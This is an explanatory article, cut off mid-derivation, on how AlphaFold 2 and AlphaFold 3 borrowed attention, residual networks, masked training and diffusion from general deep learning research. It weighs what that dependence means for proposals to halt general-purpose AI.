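# How narrow scientific AI models depend on general-purpose deep learning research

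## What narrow scientific models are and what they are said to borrow

A narrow scientific model is an AI model trained to do one kind of scientific task. The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models, which predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes almost as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold 2 cannot hold a conversation or write software, but many of the techniques used in it, its successor AlphaFold 3 and Meta's rival model ESMFold were first used to translate sentences, recognise photographs or generate pictures.

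In AI policy debates, some people who fear increasingly capable general-purpose AI want a binding halt to its advance, through limits on training, research or both. Many of them would keep narrow models like AlphaFold. Critics answer that these models depend on the research that a halt would end.

### The protein structure problem

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Each chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does, such as digesting food, carrying a signal or fighting an infection. *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of the prize, traces the problem of predicting this shape to the American scientist Christian Anfinsen. He found that a protein he had unfolded always folded back into the same shape, and concluded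 in 1961 that the sequence of amino acids alone determines the structure. In principle, then, a chemist who knows the sequence can work out the shape, but there are too many possible shapes to try them all. Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a chain of only 100 amino acids could take at least 10^47 shapes. Searching through them at random would take longer than the age of the universe, whereas a cell folds the chain in milliseconds.

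Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory is slow and expensive. Researchers fire X-rays at crystals of the protein, or use nuclear magnetic resonance or electron microscopes, and deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that dates from 1971 (wwPDB, *PDB Reaches a New Milestone*, 2026). *Before and after AlphaFold2* (Bertoline, Lima and colleagues, 2023) reports that in January 2023 the archive had 200,988 entries, while the main database of protein sequences had 229,580,745, or more than a thousand sequences for every structure. By May 2026 the archive had grown to 253,091 entries, according to its Japanese branch, PDBj (2026).

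Those measured structures also serve as training data for a prediction model. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis recalls that about 150,000 known structures were available to AlphaFold and that this was "just about enough data". AlphaFold did not borrow this data from other branches of AI; structural biologists had spent decades producing it.

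Evolution supplies a further clue. Related organisms carry slightly different versions of the same protein, and biologists line up the versions position by position in a table, the multiple sequence alignment (MSA). Here is an invented one, with four sequences of eight amino acids, each letter standing for one amino acid:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | M | G | D | A | S | T | K | P |
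| Species 2 | M | G | K | A | S | T | D | P |
| Species 3 | M | G | L | A | T | T | V | P |
| Species 4 | M | G | D | A | T | T | K | P |

Most positions are the same in every species. Position 5 switches between S and T independently of the others, but positions 3 and 7 change together. Where position 3 has D (aspartic acid, negatively charged), position 7 has K (lysine, positively charged). In species 2 the charges are swapped. In species 3 both positions have water-repellent amino acids, L (leucine) and V (valine). A likely explanation is that the two amino acids touch in the folded protein, so a change in one tends to survive only when the other changes to match. The alignment can therefore reveal which parts of the chain lie close together, even though it contains no measurement of the protein's shape.

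Real alignments are much larger and messier. If position 3 touches position 7, and position 7 touches position 20, then positions 3 and 20 will also vary together even though they never touch. This confusion kept contact predictions unreliable for about twenty years, according to the Nobel committee's technical account, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024). Accuracy jumped in 2016, after researchers found ways to separate direct from indirect links and combined these methods with machine learning. So part of the progress came from statistical methods that specialists developed for this problem before AlphaFold existed.

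Predicting structures that are already in the archive is not a fair test, so in 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction), a blind test held every two years. Laboratories withhold newly determined structures, entrants receive only the sequences, and assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. The usual score, the global distance test (GDT), is the percentage of amino acids placed close to their true positions, averaged over several distance cutoffs from about 1 to 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

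The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that the best average score on the hardest targets stayed below 40 until 2016. It rose to about 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold entered with a type of network from image recognition, and to about 90 in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 entered with a type of network from machine translation. A score of 90 is considered roughly as accurate as an experiment. Each rise coincided with the use of a borrowed type of network, and much of the case that narrow models depend on general-purpose research starts from that coincidence. But it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much the borrowed networks contributed. DeepMind redesigned nearly everything between 2018 and 2020, and the academy's popular account credits Jumper's knowledge of proteins along with the new network.

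Protein structure prediction still had unsolved problems after 2020. Bertoline and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2 does badly on the floppy regions of proteins and gives a single shape for proteins that switch between several, and that its predictions barely reflect the damage a single mutation can do. CASP now concentrates on areas where deep learning falls short, according to RCSB PDB, the archive's American branch, and Moult told Scientific American in 2026 that a string of problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet". Because such problems remain, it still matters where the next method comes from.

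### The borrowed machinery

A protein can be treated as several kinds of data, each suited to tools from a different branch of deep learning. In *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, a primer for structural biologists, Bochtler (2024) compares a protein to a text in the alphabet of amino acids, to an image, and to a network of contacts like the ones on social media.

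A *neural network* is made of layers of simple units that have adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this many times. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

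In a *convolution*, each unit takes its input from one small patch of the data, and the network applies the same small set of weights to every patch. A network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner of a photograph can therefore detect it anywhere, and later layers combine edges into larger shapes. Convolutions dominated image recognition for years. The first AlphaFold could use convolutions because a chart of the distances between every pair of amino acids in a protein looks much like an image.

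*Attention* lets every element of the input draw on every other, however far apart they are. Bochtler's example is the word "bank", whose meaning differs between a sentence about closing hours and one about a muddy river. An attention layer compares each word with all the others, turns the comparisons into weights, and replaces the word's numerical description with a weighted mix of all the descriptions. The new description of "bank" is then closer to money or to water, depending on the sentence. Training determines what the comparison responds to. Attention is appealing for proteins because two amino acids may be hundreds of places apart in the chain and still touch in the folded shape.

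A *transformer* is a network built mainly from attention layers, with small ordinary networks in between. Researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. Because attention by itself ignores word order, they added a signal that marks each word's position. One half of the original transformer processed the source sentence, and the other half produced the translation word by word. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, descend from this design.

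*Masked-word training* teaches a transformer without anyone having to label the data. The computer hides some of the words in a text and trains the network to fill them in, so the text supplies the answers. A protein language model learns the same way from amino-acid sequences. To fill in position 7 of the toy alignment above, a network has to learn that the answer depends on position 3, and in doing so it learns something about the protein's shape.

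A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. In training, the computer adds varying amounts of random noise to images, and the network learns to estimate the clean originals. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. A diffusion model for molecules works on the positions of atoms instead of pixels.

### Three meanings of "general AI research"

Someone who says that AlphaFold owes its success to general AI research may mean any of three activities, and AlphaFold may have relied on some of them much more than others.

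General-purpose deep learning research here means work on methods that suit many kinds of data, such as attention or diffusion. It does not require an interest in general AI. The inventors of the transformer, for example, were working on translation. This kind of research can also take place within narrow projects. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, could only play Go, but DeepMind wanted to build general AI and used the game to develop methods. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes AlphaGo as the sign that the techniques were ready for scientific problems.

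Building general-purpose AI systems, single models that can do many different tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a separate activity. A translation method can help a protein model even if nobody ever turns the method into a chatbot, so relying on methods research doesn't prove that a narrow model relies on chatbots. General-purpose systems might help in other ways, by writing code or preparing data. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a complete moratorium, gives a hypothetical example: a weak general model would extract bare medical facts from research papers, and a separate, narrower model would learn from those facts alone. Hassabis expects general systems to use narrow ones too, calling on AlphaFold whenever they need a protein's structure. Hassabis, who heads a company that sells general models, also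 holds that specialised models will not be enough for the most fundamental breakthroughs. That claim is about the limits of narrow models, and it could be true even if they were able to improve entirely on their own.

The third activity is the industrial supply of chips, software, trained staff and money. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* notes that large technology companies developed much of recent deep learning or deployed it at scale, and names BERT, Google's masked-word language model, among the results. Sharing a supplier creates a dependence even where no ideas are shared. In the comments under *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant points out that limits on the supply of graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, would also raise the cost of training robots. Such limits would raise the cost of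 training protein models too.

A halt can affect some of these activities without affecting others. A ban on ever-larger chatbots could leave a university group free to invent a new kind of network layer. A cap on chip production, however, would make training more expensive for everyone, including biologists.

### Tool AI and the dependence argument

The best-developed plan for keeping the benefits of AI under a halt is in *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025). He would bar AI that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable, and build tool AI instead, which he defines in the chapter *Engineering the future* as AI that is "a controllable tool for human use". He expects limits on computation to lead companies to make smaller systems better and more specialised, but accepts that some cures would take longer to arrive.

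Tool AI is a wider category than narrow AI. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as a narrow system, but his category of tool AI may also include general models of roughly human ability, as long as people keep firm control of them. A narrow system may not stay narrow as it improves. MIRI argues that an AI which keeps getting better at medicine must eventually get smarter in general, because the facts of medicine are "shadows cast by a larger world". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences, is a long way from that point, so the warning applies more to the broad "biology models" that some advocates of narrow AI have in mind.

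The objection that a halt would starve such tools of new methods, the dependence argument, mostly turns up in fragments. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* likens a pause in AI today to a pause in electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too. Put together from such pieces, the argument runs as follows:

1. Narrow scientific models made their great advances with methods borrowed from outside their own sciences.
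2. Those methods came from general AI research.
3. A halt would stop general AI research.
4. Nothing else would supply the methods that the research would have produced.

So if narrow scientific models need new methods to improve, and not just more measured structures, a halt would deprive them of those methods.

The argument works only if "general AI research" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If the borrowed methods came from small academic and industrial projects on translation and images, while a halt stopped only the training of the largest general-purpose systems, both premises could be true in some sense and the conclusion could still be false.

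Opponents of the argument dispute different premises. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, maintains that the dangerous systems look like large language models and medical AI does not, so caution about the dangerous systems need not delay medical AI. This assumes that the two share no upstream research, which premises 1 and 2 deny. Beren (2026), in *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause*, disputes premise 3. Beren proposes to pause only the work that could lead to AI improving itself, and expects the money and computers now used for that work to move to fields like biology. Beren guesses that putting a leading general model's whole budget of data and computation into biology would make it 10 to 100 times more capable in that field. No experiment supports this figure. Beren also concedes that such a selective pause would be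 much harder to enforce than a plain limit on computing, and that the pause would cover AI research, which is a problem for the proposal if protein models draw on that research.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. The model builders' papers show where a component came from, which is relevant to premises 1 and 2, but a citation does not prove that the component made the model more accurate. Ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one part and retrain the model, come closer to proving it. Scaling experiments, which train one design at several sizes, show how much a borrowed method improves with more computation. The record in weather forecasting, genomics and materials science shows whether proteins are a special case. Premise 3 depends on what draft agreements would forbid, and on whether the experiments that produced the borrowed methods were large enough to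 fall under a limit on training. The movement of staff, money and chips is relevant to premises 3 and 4. Nobody can observe a world under a halt, so premise 4 has to rest on counterfactual reasoning from all the other evidence.

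## Evidence from the papers: how attention reached AlphaFold 2

Protein models were already borrowing from other branches of deep learning before AlphaFold 2. Between 2016 and 2018, the leading systems took their networks from image recognition. DeepMind redesigned its model only after concluding that the earlier approach would not reach experimental accuracy. Researchers cited their sources for both generations, so readers can trace most parts of AlphaFold 2 to the fields they came from.

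### Protein structures as images

Before AlphaFold 2, most successful programs first estimated which amino acids lie close together, then built a three-dimensional shape to fit those estimates. The estimates form a contact map, a square grid with one row and one column per amino acid. A mark in the grid means that the two amino acids lie within 8 Å of each other.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*, treated this grid as an image. Their system, RaptorX-Contact, labels each cell as contact or non-contact, as an image program might label each pixel of a photograph as road or sky. It uses a *residual network*, a design from computer vision that had excelled in several contests in 2015. Each block of layers in a residual network computes a correction F(x) and adds it to the input x, so the output is x + F(x). A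 block can leave its input almost unchanged when it has no useful correction to add, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. RaptorX-Contact had dozens of layers, whereas one earlier contact predictor had stopped improving at about ten.

RaptorX-Contact was much more accurate than MetaPSICOV, the best contact predictor at the 2014 CASP. For a protein of length L, the usual test takes the L long-range contacts that a program rates most likely and measures what percentage are real. RaptorX-Contact averaged 47%, and MetaPSICOV averaged 30%. RaptorX-Contact's predictions led to a correct fold for 203 of 579 test proteins, compared with 79 for MetaPSICOV's. RaptorX-Contact received only a subset of MetaPSICOV's input data, so extra data can't explain the gain. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the deeper network and to predicting all of a protein's contacts together.

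They also had to adjust the borrowed method. An image program can shrink every photograph to a standard size, but a contact map needs a prediction for every pair of amino acids. Fewer than 2% of the pairs are contacts, so a program that always predicted "no contact" would be useless even though it would be right more than 98% of the time.

DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which entered CASP in 2018, took the same approach further. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of 220 residual blocks, similar in structure to those used for recognising images. Its convolutions were *dilated*: each sampled pixels some distance apart, and so covered a wider area without extra computation. For each pair of amino acids, the network divided the range from 2 to 22 Å into 64 bins and gave a probability for each bin, which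 is much more informative than a yes or no. A separate procedure then bent a model of the chain, step by step, until its distances agreed with the predictions. In the slides *Deep Learning for de novo structure modelling*, Senior says that a distance map suits convolutions because distances constrain their neighbours, so information spreads locally across the map.

On the 43 targets with no known structure to copy from, AlphaFold produced an accurate shape for 24, and the next best method did so for 14. *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations* (Yang et al., 2020) points out that all three top groups used deep residual networks with dilated convolutions and fed them statistics about which positions change together, so the borrowed network can't account for AlphaFold's lead. Senior and colleagues attribute the accuracy of AlphaFold's predicted distances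 to a combination of network design, training and data preparation.

*Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) quotes an interview in which Hassabis recalls that the team pushed the first AlphaFold as far as it could and realised about six months after the contest that it would not reach atomic accuracy. He ordered the team to start over, and for the next six months to a year the new system was much worse than the old one.

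### The attention formula

AlphaFold 2's main ingredient, attention, came from machine translation. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the transformer to translate English into German and French. It was the first translation network to rely on attention alone. Earlier translation systems had combined attention with recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, and other researchers had used attention within a single text for summarising and reading comprehension. Like attention, convolutions can link distant positions, but they need more layers as the positions get further apart.

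The form of attention in AlphaFold 2 is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B) V

Each element of the input, here an amino acid, starts with a list of numbers that describes it. The network multiplies this list by three sets of learned weights to get three new lists, called the query, key and value. The tables Q, K and V hold these lists for all the elements, one per row, and d is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high dot product means a good match. B is a bias that adds an extra score for each pair, and Vaswani and colleagues did not have it in their formula. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Multiplying by V then gives each element a weighted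 average of all the values.

Vaswani and colleagues changed ordinary dot-product attention only by dividing the dot products by √d. Longer lists of numbers tend to produce larger dot products, and large scores push softmax towards putting nearly all the weight on one element. Training makes little progress when that happens.

As an example, take positions 3, 5 and 7 of the invented alignment in the previous section, where positions 3 and 7 changed together. Suppose the network is updating position 3, whose query is (1, 1, 0, 2). Here d = 4, so √d = 2. Each value is a single number to keep the sums short.

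| | Position 3 | Position 5 | Position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3, 0) |
| Dot product with the query | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Divided by √d | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight without bias | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score with bias | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weight with bias | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Value | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Without the bias, position 3 takes most of its new description from position 5, giving 0.21 × 10 + 0.58 × 20 + 0.21 × 40, or about 22. The bias represents evidence from elsewhere in the network that positions 3 and 7 are close together. With the bias, position 7 gets two thirds of the weight and the result rises to about 32, though the other positions still contribute.

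A transformer runs several of these attention calculations in parallel, each with its own learned weights, and combines the results. The original transformer had eight of these *heads* in each layer. It also had a residual connection around every layer, so the x + F(x) used in image recognition returned to protein modelling as part of a network designed for translation.

### Inside the Evoformer

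The largest part of AlphaFold 2 is the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks that work on two tables. The multiple sequence alignment (MSA) table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The pair table has a cell for every pair of positions. Every cell contains a list of numbers. Bochtler describes the pair table as a generalised contact map, and notes that older programs discarded the alignment after computing such a map from it. AlphaFold 2 keeps both tables and uses each to correct the other.

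*The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026), a guide built around a simplified version of the code, describes what happens in each block. At the start, the pair table contains no evolutionary information, only the identities of the two amino acids in each pair and how far apart they are along the chain, with every separation above 32 counted as 32. The original transformer's position signal marked absolute positions rather than relative ones.

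The block begins with *row attention*, in which each position in a sequence takes in information from the other positions in that sequence, using the formula above. The bias B comes from the pair table and is the same for every sequence because it concerns the shape that the related proteins share. *Column attention* then works down the table, so each position in a sequence takes in information from the same position in the other sequences.

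Splitting attention into rows and columns, a method called *axial attention*, greatly reduces computation. An alignment of 100 sequences and 100 positions has 10,000 cells, and comparing every cell with every other would take 100 million comparisons. Comparing cells only within each row takes 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, and doing the same within each column takes another million. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) cites two papers for the method, CCNet from 2019 and Axial-DeepLab from 2020, both on segmentation, the task of dividing a picture into labelled regions. So attention came to AlphaFold 2 partly through computer vision, which had adopted it after its success with language.

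After a small ordinary network has processed each cell of the MSA table, the *outer product mean* carries the evolutionary evidence to the pair table. For positions i and j, it takes a list of numbers from each position in one sequence, multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second, and averages the resulting grids over all the sequences. The toy alignment shows why this picks up linked changes. If the lists contain only electric charge (−1 for D, +1 for K, and 0 for L and V), positions 3 and 7 give the products −1, −1, 0 and −1. Their average is −0.75, which is negative because opposite charges occur together. If position 5 gets +1 for S and −1 for T, positions 3 and 5 give −1, +1, 0 and +1, which average only 0.25. AlphaFold 2 learns its numbers in training instead of taking them from a chemistry table.

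This step came from protein research. RaptorX-Contact already used a similar operation to turn data about single positions into data about pairs, and Jumper and colleagues cite earlier work on rawMSA, a 2019 protein network that applied the operation once. AlphaFold 2 applies it in all 48 blocks, so it keeps updating the pair table with new evidence as its representation of the alignment improves.

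The rest of the block works on the pair table alone, and the designers built some geometry into it. If amino acid 1 is 5 Å from amino acid 2, and amino acid 2 is 6 Å from amino acid 3, then amino acids 1 and 3 cannot be more than 11 Å apart. A network that corrects each pair separately can easily produce distances that no real object could have.

The *triangle multiplicative update* corrects each pair by way of every possible third amino acid. In its first form, the update to the pair (i, j) is

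gᵢⱼ × Linear(Σₖ aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ)

Here a and b are two learned versions of the pair table, Σₖ sums over all amino acids k, Linear is a learned weighted sum, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that scales the correction. Suppose a and b simply measured closeness from 0 to 1. If amino acids 1 and 2 have closeness 0.9 and 0.8 to amino acid 3, the route through 3 adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the evidence that 1 and 2 are close to each other. If their closeness to amino acid 4 is 0.1 and 0.9, the route through 4 adds only 0.09. A second form of the update does the same with the direction of the pairs reversed.

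*Triangle attention* follows. To update the pair (i, j), the network compares it with each pair (i, k) that shares an amino acid with it. Two sides of a triangle are then in play, and the third side, (j, k), enters as a bias:

weight of (i, k) = softmaxₖ(qᵢⱼ · kᵢₖ/√d + bⱼₖ)

AlphaFold 2's triangle attention is axial attention from image analysis with one added term, which only makes sense for distances between points. It does not force those distances to satisfy the triangle inequality. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper for the journal, considers this one of its main lessons. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (AlQuraishi, 2021), he writes that many groups, including his own, had been trying to enforce geometric rules directly, whereas DeepMind turned them into routes along which information can easily flow.

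### From tables to atoms

The 2018 AlphaFold needed a separate procedure to turn distances into a shape. AlphaFold 2 has a second network for this, the *structure module*, which DeepMind trained together with the Evoformer. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle that can move and turn freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. The module doesn't at first enforce the chemical bonds between neighbouring amino acids, so it can adjust every part of the protein at once without each change moving the rest of the chain.

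It moves the triangles with the help of *invariant point attention*. The score between amino acids i and j, leaving out some scaling constants, is

qᵢ · kⱼ/√d + bᵢⱼ − γ Σₚ |Tᵢqᵢₚ − Tⱼkⱼₚ|²

The first two terms are ordinary attention with a bias from the pair table. For the third, each amino acid produces several points in space, defined relative to its own triangle. Tᵢ converts the points of amino acid i into coordinates shared by the whole protein. The network then takes the squared distances between the query points of i and the key points of j, multiplies them by a learned positive number γ, and subtracts the result from the score. The farther apart the points of two amino acids are, the more their score drops. Turning or moving the whole protein doesn't change these distances, so it doesn't affect the result.

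AlQuraishi thinks the idea was inspired by the Structured Transformer, a 2019 network for designing proteins that John Ingraham and colleagues adapted from the transformer. Jumper and colleagues call that network's method "a related construction".

DeepMind trained the structure module using a measure of how wrong a predicted shape is, called the *frame-aligned point error*. It lays one predicted triangle exactly over the corresponding true one, measures how far every atom is from its true position, and repeats this for every triangle in the protein. The error is the average of these distances, with a cap on how much any one of them can count. Comparing only the distances between atoms would not distinguish a shape from its mirror image, because those distances are the same in both, as they are in a left and a right glove. The frame-aligned point error also recognizes partly correct predictions.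 If two halves of a protein are each folded correctly but joined at the wrong angle, aligning a triangle in the first half leaves only the second half misplaced, so the first half adds nothing to the error.

### Training methods from language and vision

The 2018 AlphaFold was given evolutionary evidence as 484 numbers per pair of positions, calculated by a statistical model that specialists had developed for proteins. AlphaFold 2 learns to extract the evidence itself, partly through BERT's masked-word training, a 2019 method that DeepMind applied to the amino acids in the alignment. BERT trained on masked text before it trained on particular tasks, but AlphaFold 2 does its masked training and structure training at the same time, on the same examples.

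DeepMind also used *self-distillation* to make up for the shortage of measured structures. The team first trained a network on the Protein Data Bank and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences that had none. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of its examples from the confident predictions and one quarter from measured structures. The new network received only cropped proteins and thinned-out alignments, so it could not simply reproduce the old network's predictions. Jumper and colleagues compare this to "noisy student" training, which other researchers published in 2020 for classifying photographs. They report that the architecture reaches high accuracy when trained on measured structures alone, and that self-distillation improves accuracy considerably.

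*Recycling* means feeding the network's output back in as input so that the network can refine its prediction. With three repeats, a protein passes through the equivalent of 192 Evoformer blocks. The team cites two related approaches, a 2010 method for analysing brain scans and a 2016 method for locating people's limbs in photographs.

DeepMind wrote the model in TensorFlow, Google's general software library for neural networks, released in 2015, and trained it on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. DeepMind also used programs from biology to find related sequences and to clean up the finished structure with a physical model of the forces between atoms.

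The complete system entered CASP14 in 2020. Its median error along the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-placed 5% of amino acids, was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Across all atoms, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å respectively. The system was also accurate outside the contest, with a median backbone error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had published after the training data ended.

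### Borrowed, adapted and invented parts

| Part of AlphaFold 2 | Source and date | What DeepMind changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Borrowed as it stood** | | |
| Dot-product attention with several heads | Transformer, for translation, 2017 | Nothing in the core formula |
| Residual connections | Image recognition, 2015 | Nothing |
| TensorFlow and TPU chips | Google; TensorFlow dates from 2015 | Nothing |
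| **Adapted** | | |
| Row and column attention | Image segmentation, 2019 and 2020 | Added a bias from the pair table |
| Masked training | BERT, for language, 2019 | Applied it to alignments, alongside structure training |
| Self-distillation | Noisy student, for photographs, 2020 | Used cropped proteins and thinned alignments as the noise |
| Recycling | Brain scans, 2010; human poses, 2016 | Applied it to the whole network |
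| Outer product | Protein networks, 2016 and 2019 | Repeated it in every block |
| **Invented for proteins** | | |
| Triangle multiplicative update | DeepMind | |
| Third-side bias in triangle attention | DeepMind, added to axial attention | |
| Invariant point attention | DeepMind, with roots in a 2019 protein-design network | |
| Frame-aligned point error | DeepMind | |

What AlphaFold 2 inherited and what it invented is open to argument, since invariant point attention is new but derives from the 2017 attention formula. Even so, the inventions are substantial. AlQuraishi estimates that the AlphaFold 2 paper contains enough new ideas for six or seven good machine-learning papers.

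Several of the parts DeepMind adapted were no more than two years old when AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, so AlphaFold 2 depended on current research. The adapted parts came from projects on translation, photographs and medical scans. None of these projects was an attempt to build a single system that could do everything, although BERT, which users could adapt to many language tasks, came closest. The record therefore supports the premise that the methods came from general AI research only if "general AI research" means general-purpose deep learning research.

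Offert, Kim and Cai (2024), in *Synthesizing Proteins on the Graphics Card*, reject the explanation that attention transferred to proteins because proteins resemble language. They argue that a transformer turns its input into points in a continuous space before attention begins, and that nothing about this process is specific to language. If they are right, AlphaFold 2 uses a general way of mixing information that happened to mature in translation research but might have matured in another field. Axial attention fits their view, since it was used in image analysis before AlphaFold 2.

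Methods can also be similar without one having influenced the other. At CASP14 DeepMind called its geometric attention an "SE(3)-equivariant transformer", the name of a published method from another group, and AlQuraishi and many other observers assumed a connection. The final paper described a different design, and he now sees no reason to think that either influenced the other. A team at Facebook built the MSA Transformer at about the same time as DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, and apparently independently, though both combine attention with masked training on alignments.

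A clear line of descent also does not prove that a part was necessary. AlQuraishi was shocked to learn how little accuracy AlphaFold 2 lost without invariant point attention, its most celebrated component. For the pair table, Jumper and colleagues first developed the triangle multiplicative update as a less computationally demanding replacement for triangle attention. They found that a network with either one alone still predicts structures accurately, though both together do better. DeepMind therefore had its own substitute for attention in that part of the model. Those tests still used row and column attention for the alignment, so they do not show whether AlphaFold 2 could have worked without the transformer's formula altogether.

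## Evidence from the papers: how image diffusion reached AlphaFold 3

Proteins do much of their work by binding to other molecules, such as DNA, drugs and other proteins. AlphaFold 2 predicted only the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, predicts the joint shape of a protein and whatever is bound to it. It keeps a simplified form of the middle of AlphaFold 2's network and replaces the end with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Diffusion came to image generation from physics, so it took a longer route to proteins than attention did.

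### From physics to pictures

A generative model has to capture which data are likely. Simple probability distributions, such as the bell curve, are easy to calculate with but cannot describe photographs. Flexible ones can describe almost anything, but using them usually means dividing by a constant that is impractical to compute. To avoid this trade-off, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues proposed a new method in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They destroyed the structure in the data over many small random steps, until only noise remained, and trained a network to undo the steps one at a time.

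The idea of gradually turning one distribution into another came from non-equilibrium statistical physics, the study of systems that are still changing. A mathematical result from 1949 made the process manageable to reverse by showing that, if each step is small enough, the reverse step has the same form as the forward one. When the forward steps add bell-curve noise, the network therefore has to learn only the centre and width of a bell curve for each reverse step. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tried the method on a two-dimensional spiral, strings of zeros and ones, handwritten digits and small photographs. They noted that it could in principle capture any distribution.

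For five years nobody showed that diffusion could produce high-quality pictures. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) did, using 1,000 denoising steps and a simpler training task in which the network predicted the noise in a noisy image. Ho and colleagues also dropped the weights that the theory assigned to the different noise levels, so that training concentrated on the harder, noisier images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, this improved the usual measure of image quality from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better). They had to generate pictures to find out that the theoretically exact version gave worse results.

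Ho and colleagues' network itself combined borrowed parts. Its backbone was a U-Net, a convolutional design that, as Bochtler notes, researchers first used to analyse medical images. Ho and colleagues added attention layers and used the position signal from the 2017 transformer to represent how noisy the input was.

Running a network 1,000 times for each picture was slow. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) kept the same training but changed the sampling method, making sampling 10 to 50 times faster. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) cut the number of network runs about tenfold by having the network also learn how much randomness each step should have.

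By 2022 several recipes for diffusion models were competing, each with its own theory. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) rewrote them in one notation and found that a designer could change the noise levels, the sampling procedure or the network largely without redoing the rest. A better sampler improved an existing image model from 2.07 to 1.55 on the same quality measure, without any retraining. The new recipe needed about 35 network runs to generate a small picture. In principle it worked with any network, including one for molecules. DeepMind cites this paper for AlphaFold 3's diffusion method.

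The history gives only limited support to the argument that scientists who model molecules, many of whom know statistical physics well, might have developed diffusion without help from AI research. Physics supplied the principle in 2015, but the first recipe that gave high-quality results took another five years, and the decisive experiments were on images. But the researchers, at Stanford, Berkeley and the chip company NVIDIA, were studying how to generate data, not trying to build general-purpose AI systems. Karras and colleagues used images of only 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels for their main comparisons.

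### The mathematics of denoising

In the notation of Karras and colleagues, training starts with a clean example *y*, which may be an image or a list of atom coordinates. The computer adds random noise *n*, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network D receives the noisy data and the value of σ, and tries to recover *y*. Its error is

λ(σ) × |D(y + n; σ) − y|²

averaged over many examples, many random draws of noise and many values of σ. The vertical bars mean that the computer squares the difference for every pixel or coordinate and adds up the results.

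The weight λ(σ) keeps the easy cases from disappearing. When there is little noise, even a poor network is nearly right, so the squared errors are tiny and would hardly affect training. Karras and colleagues set

λ(σ) = (σ² + s²)/(σs)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the clean data, 0.5 for their images. At σ = 0.1 the weight is 104, and at σ = 10 it is about 4.

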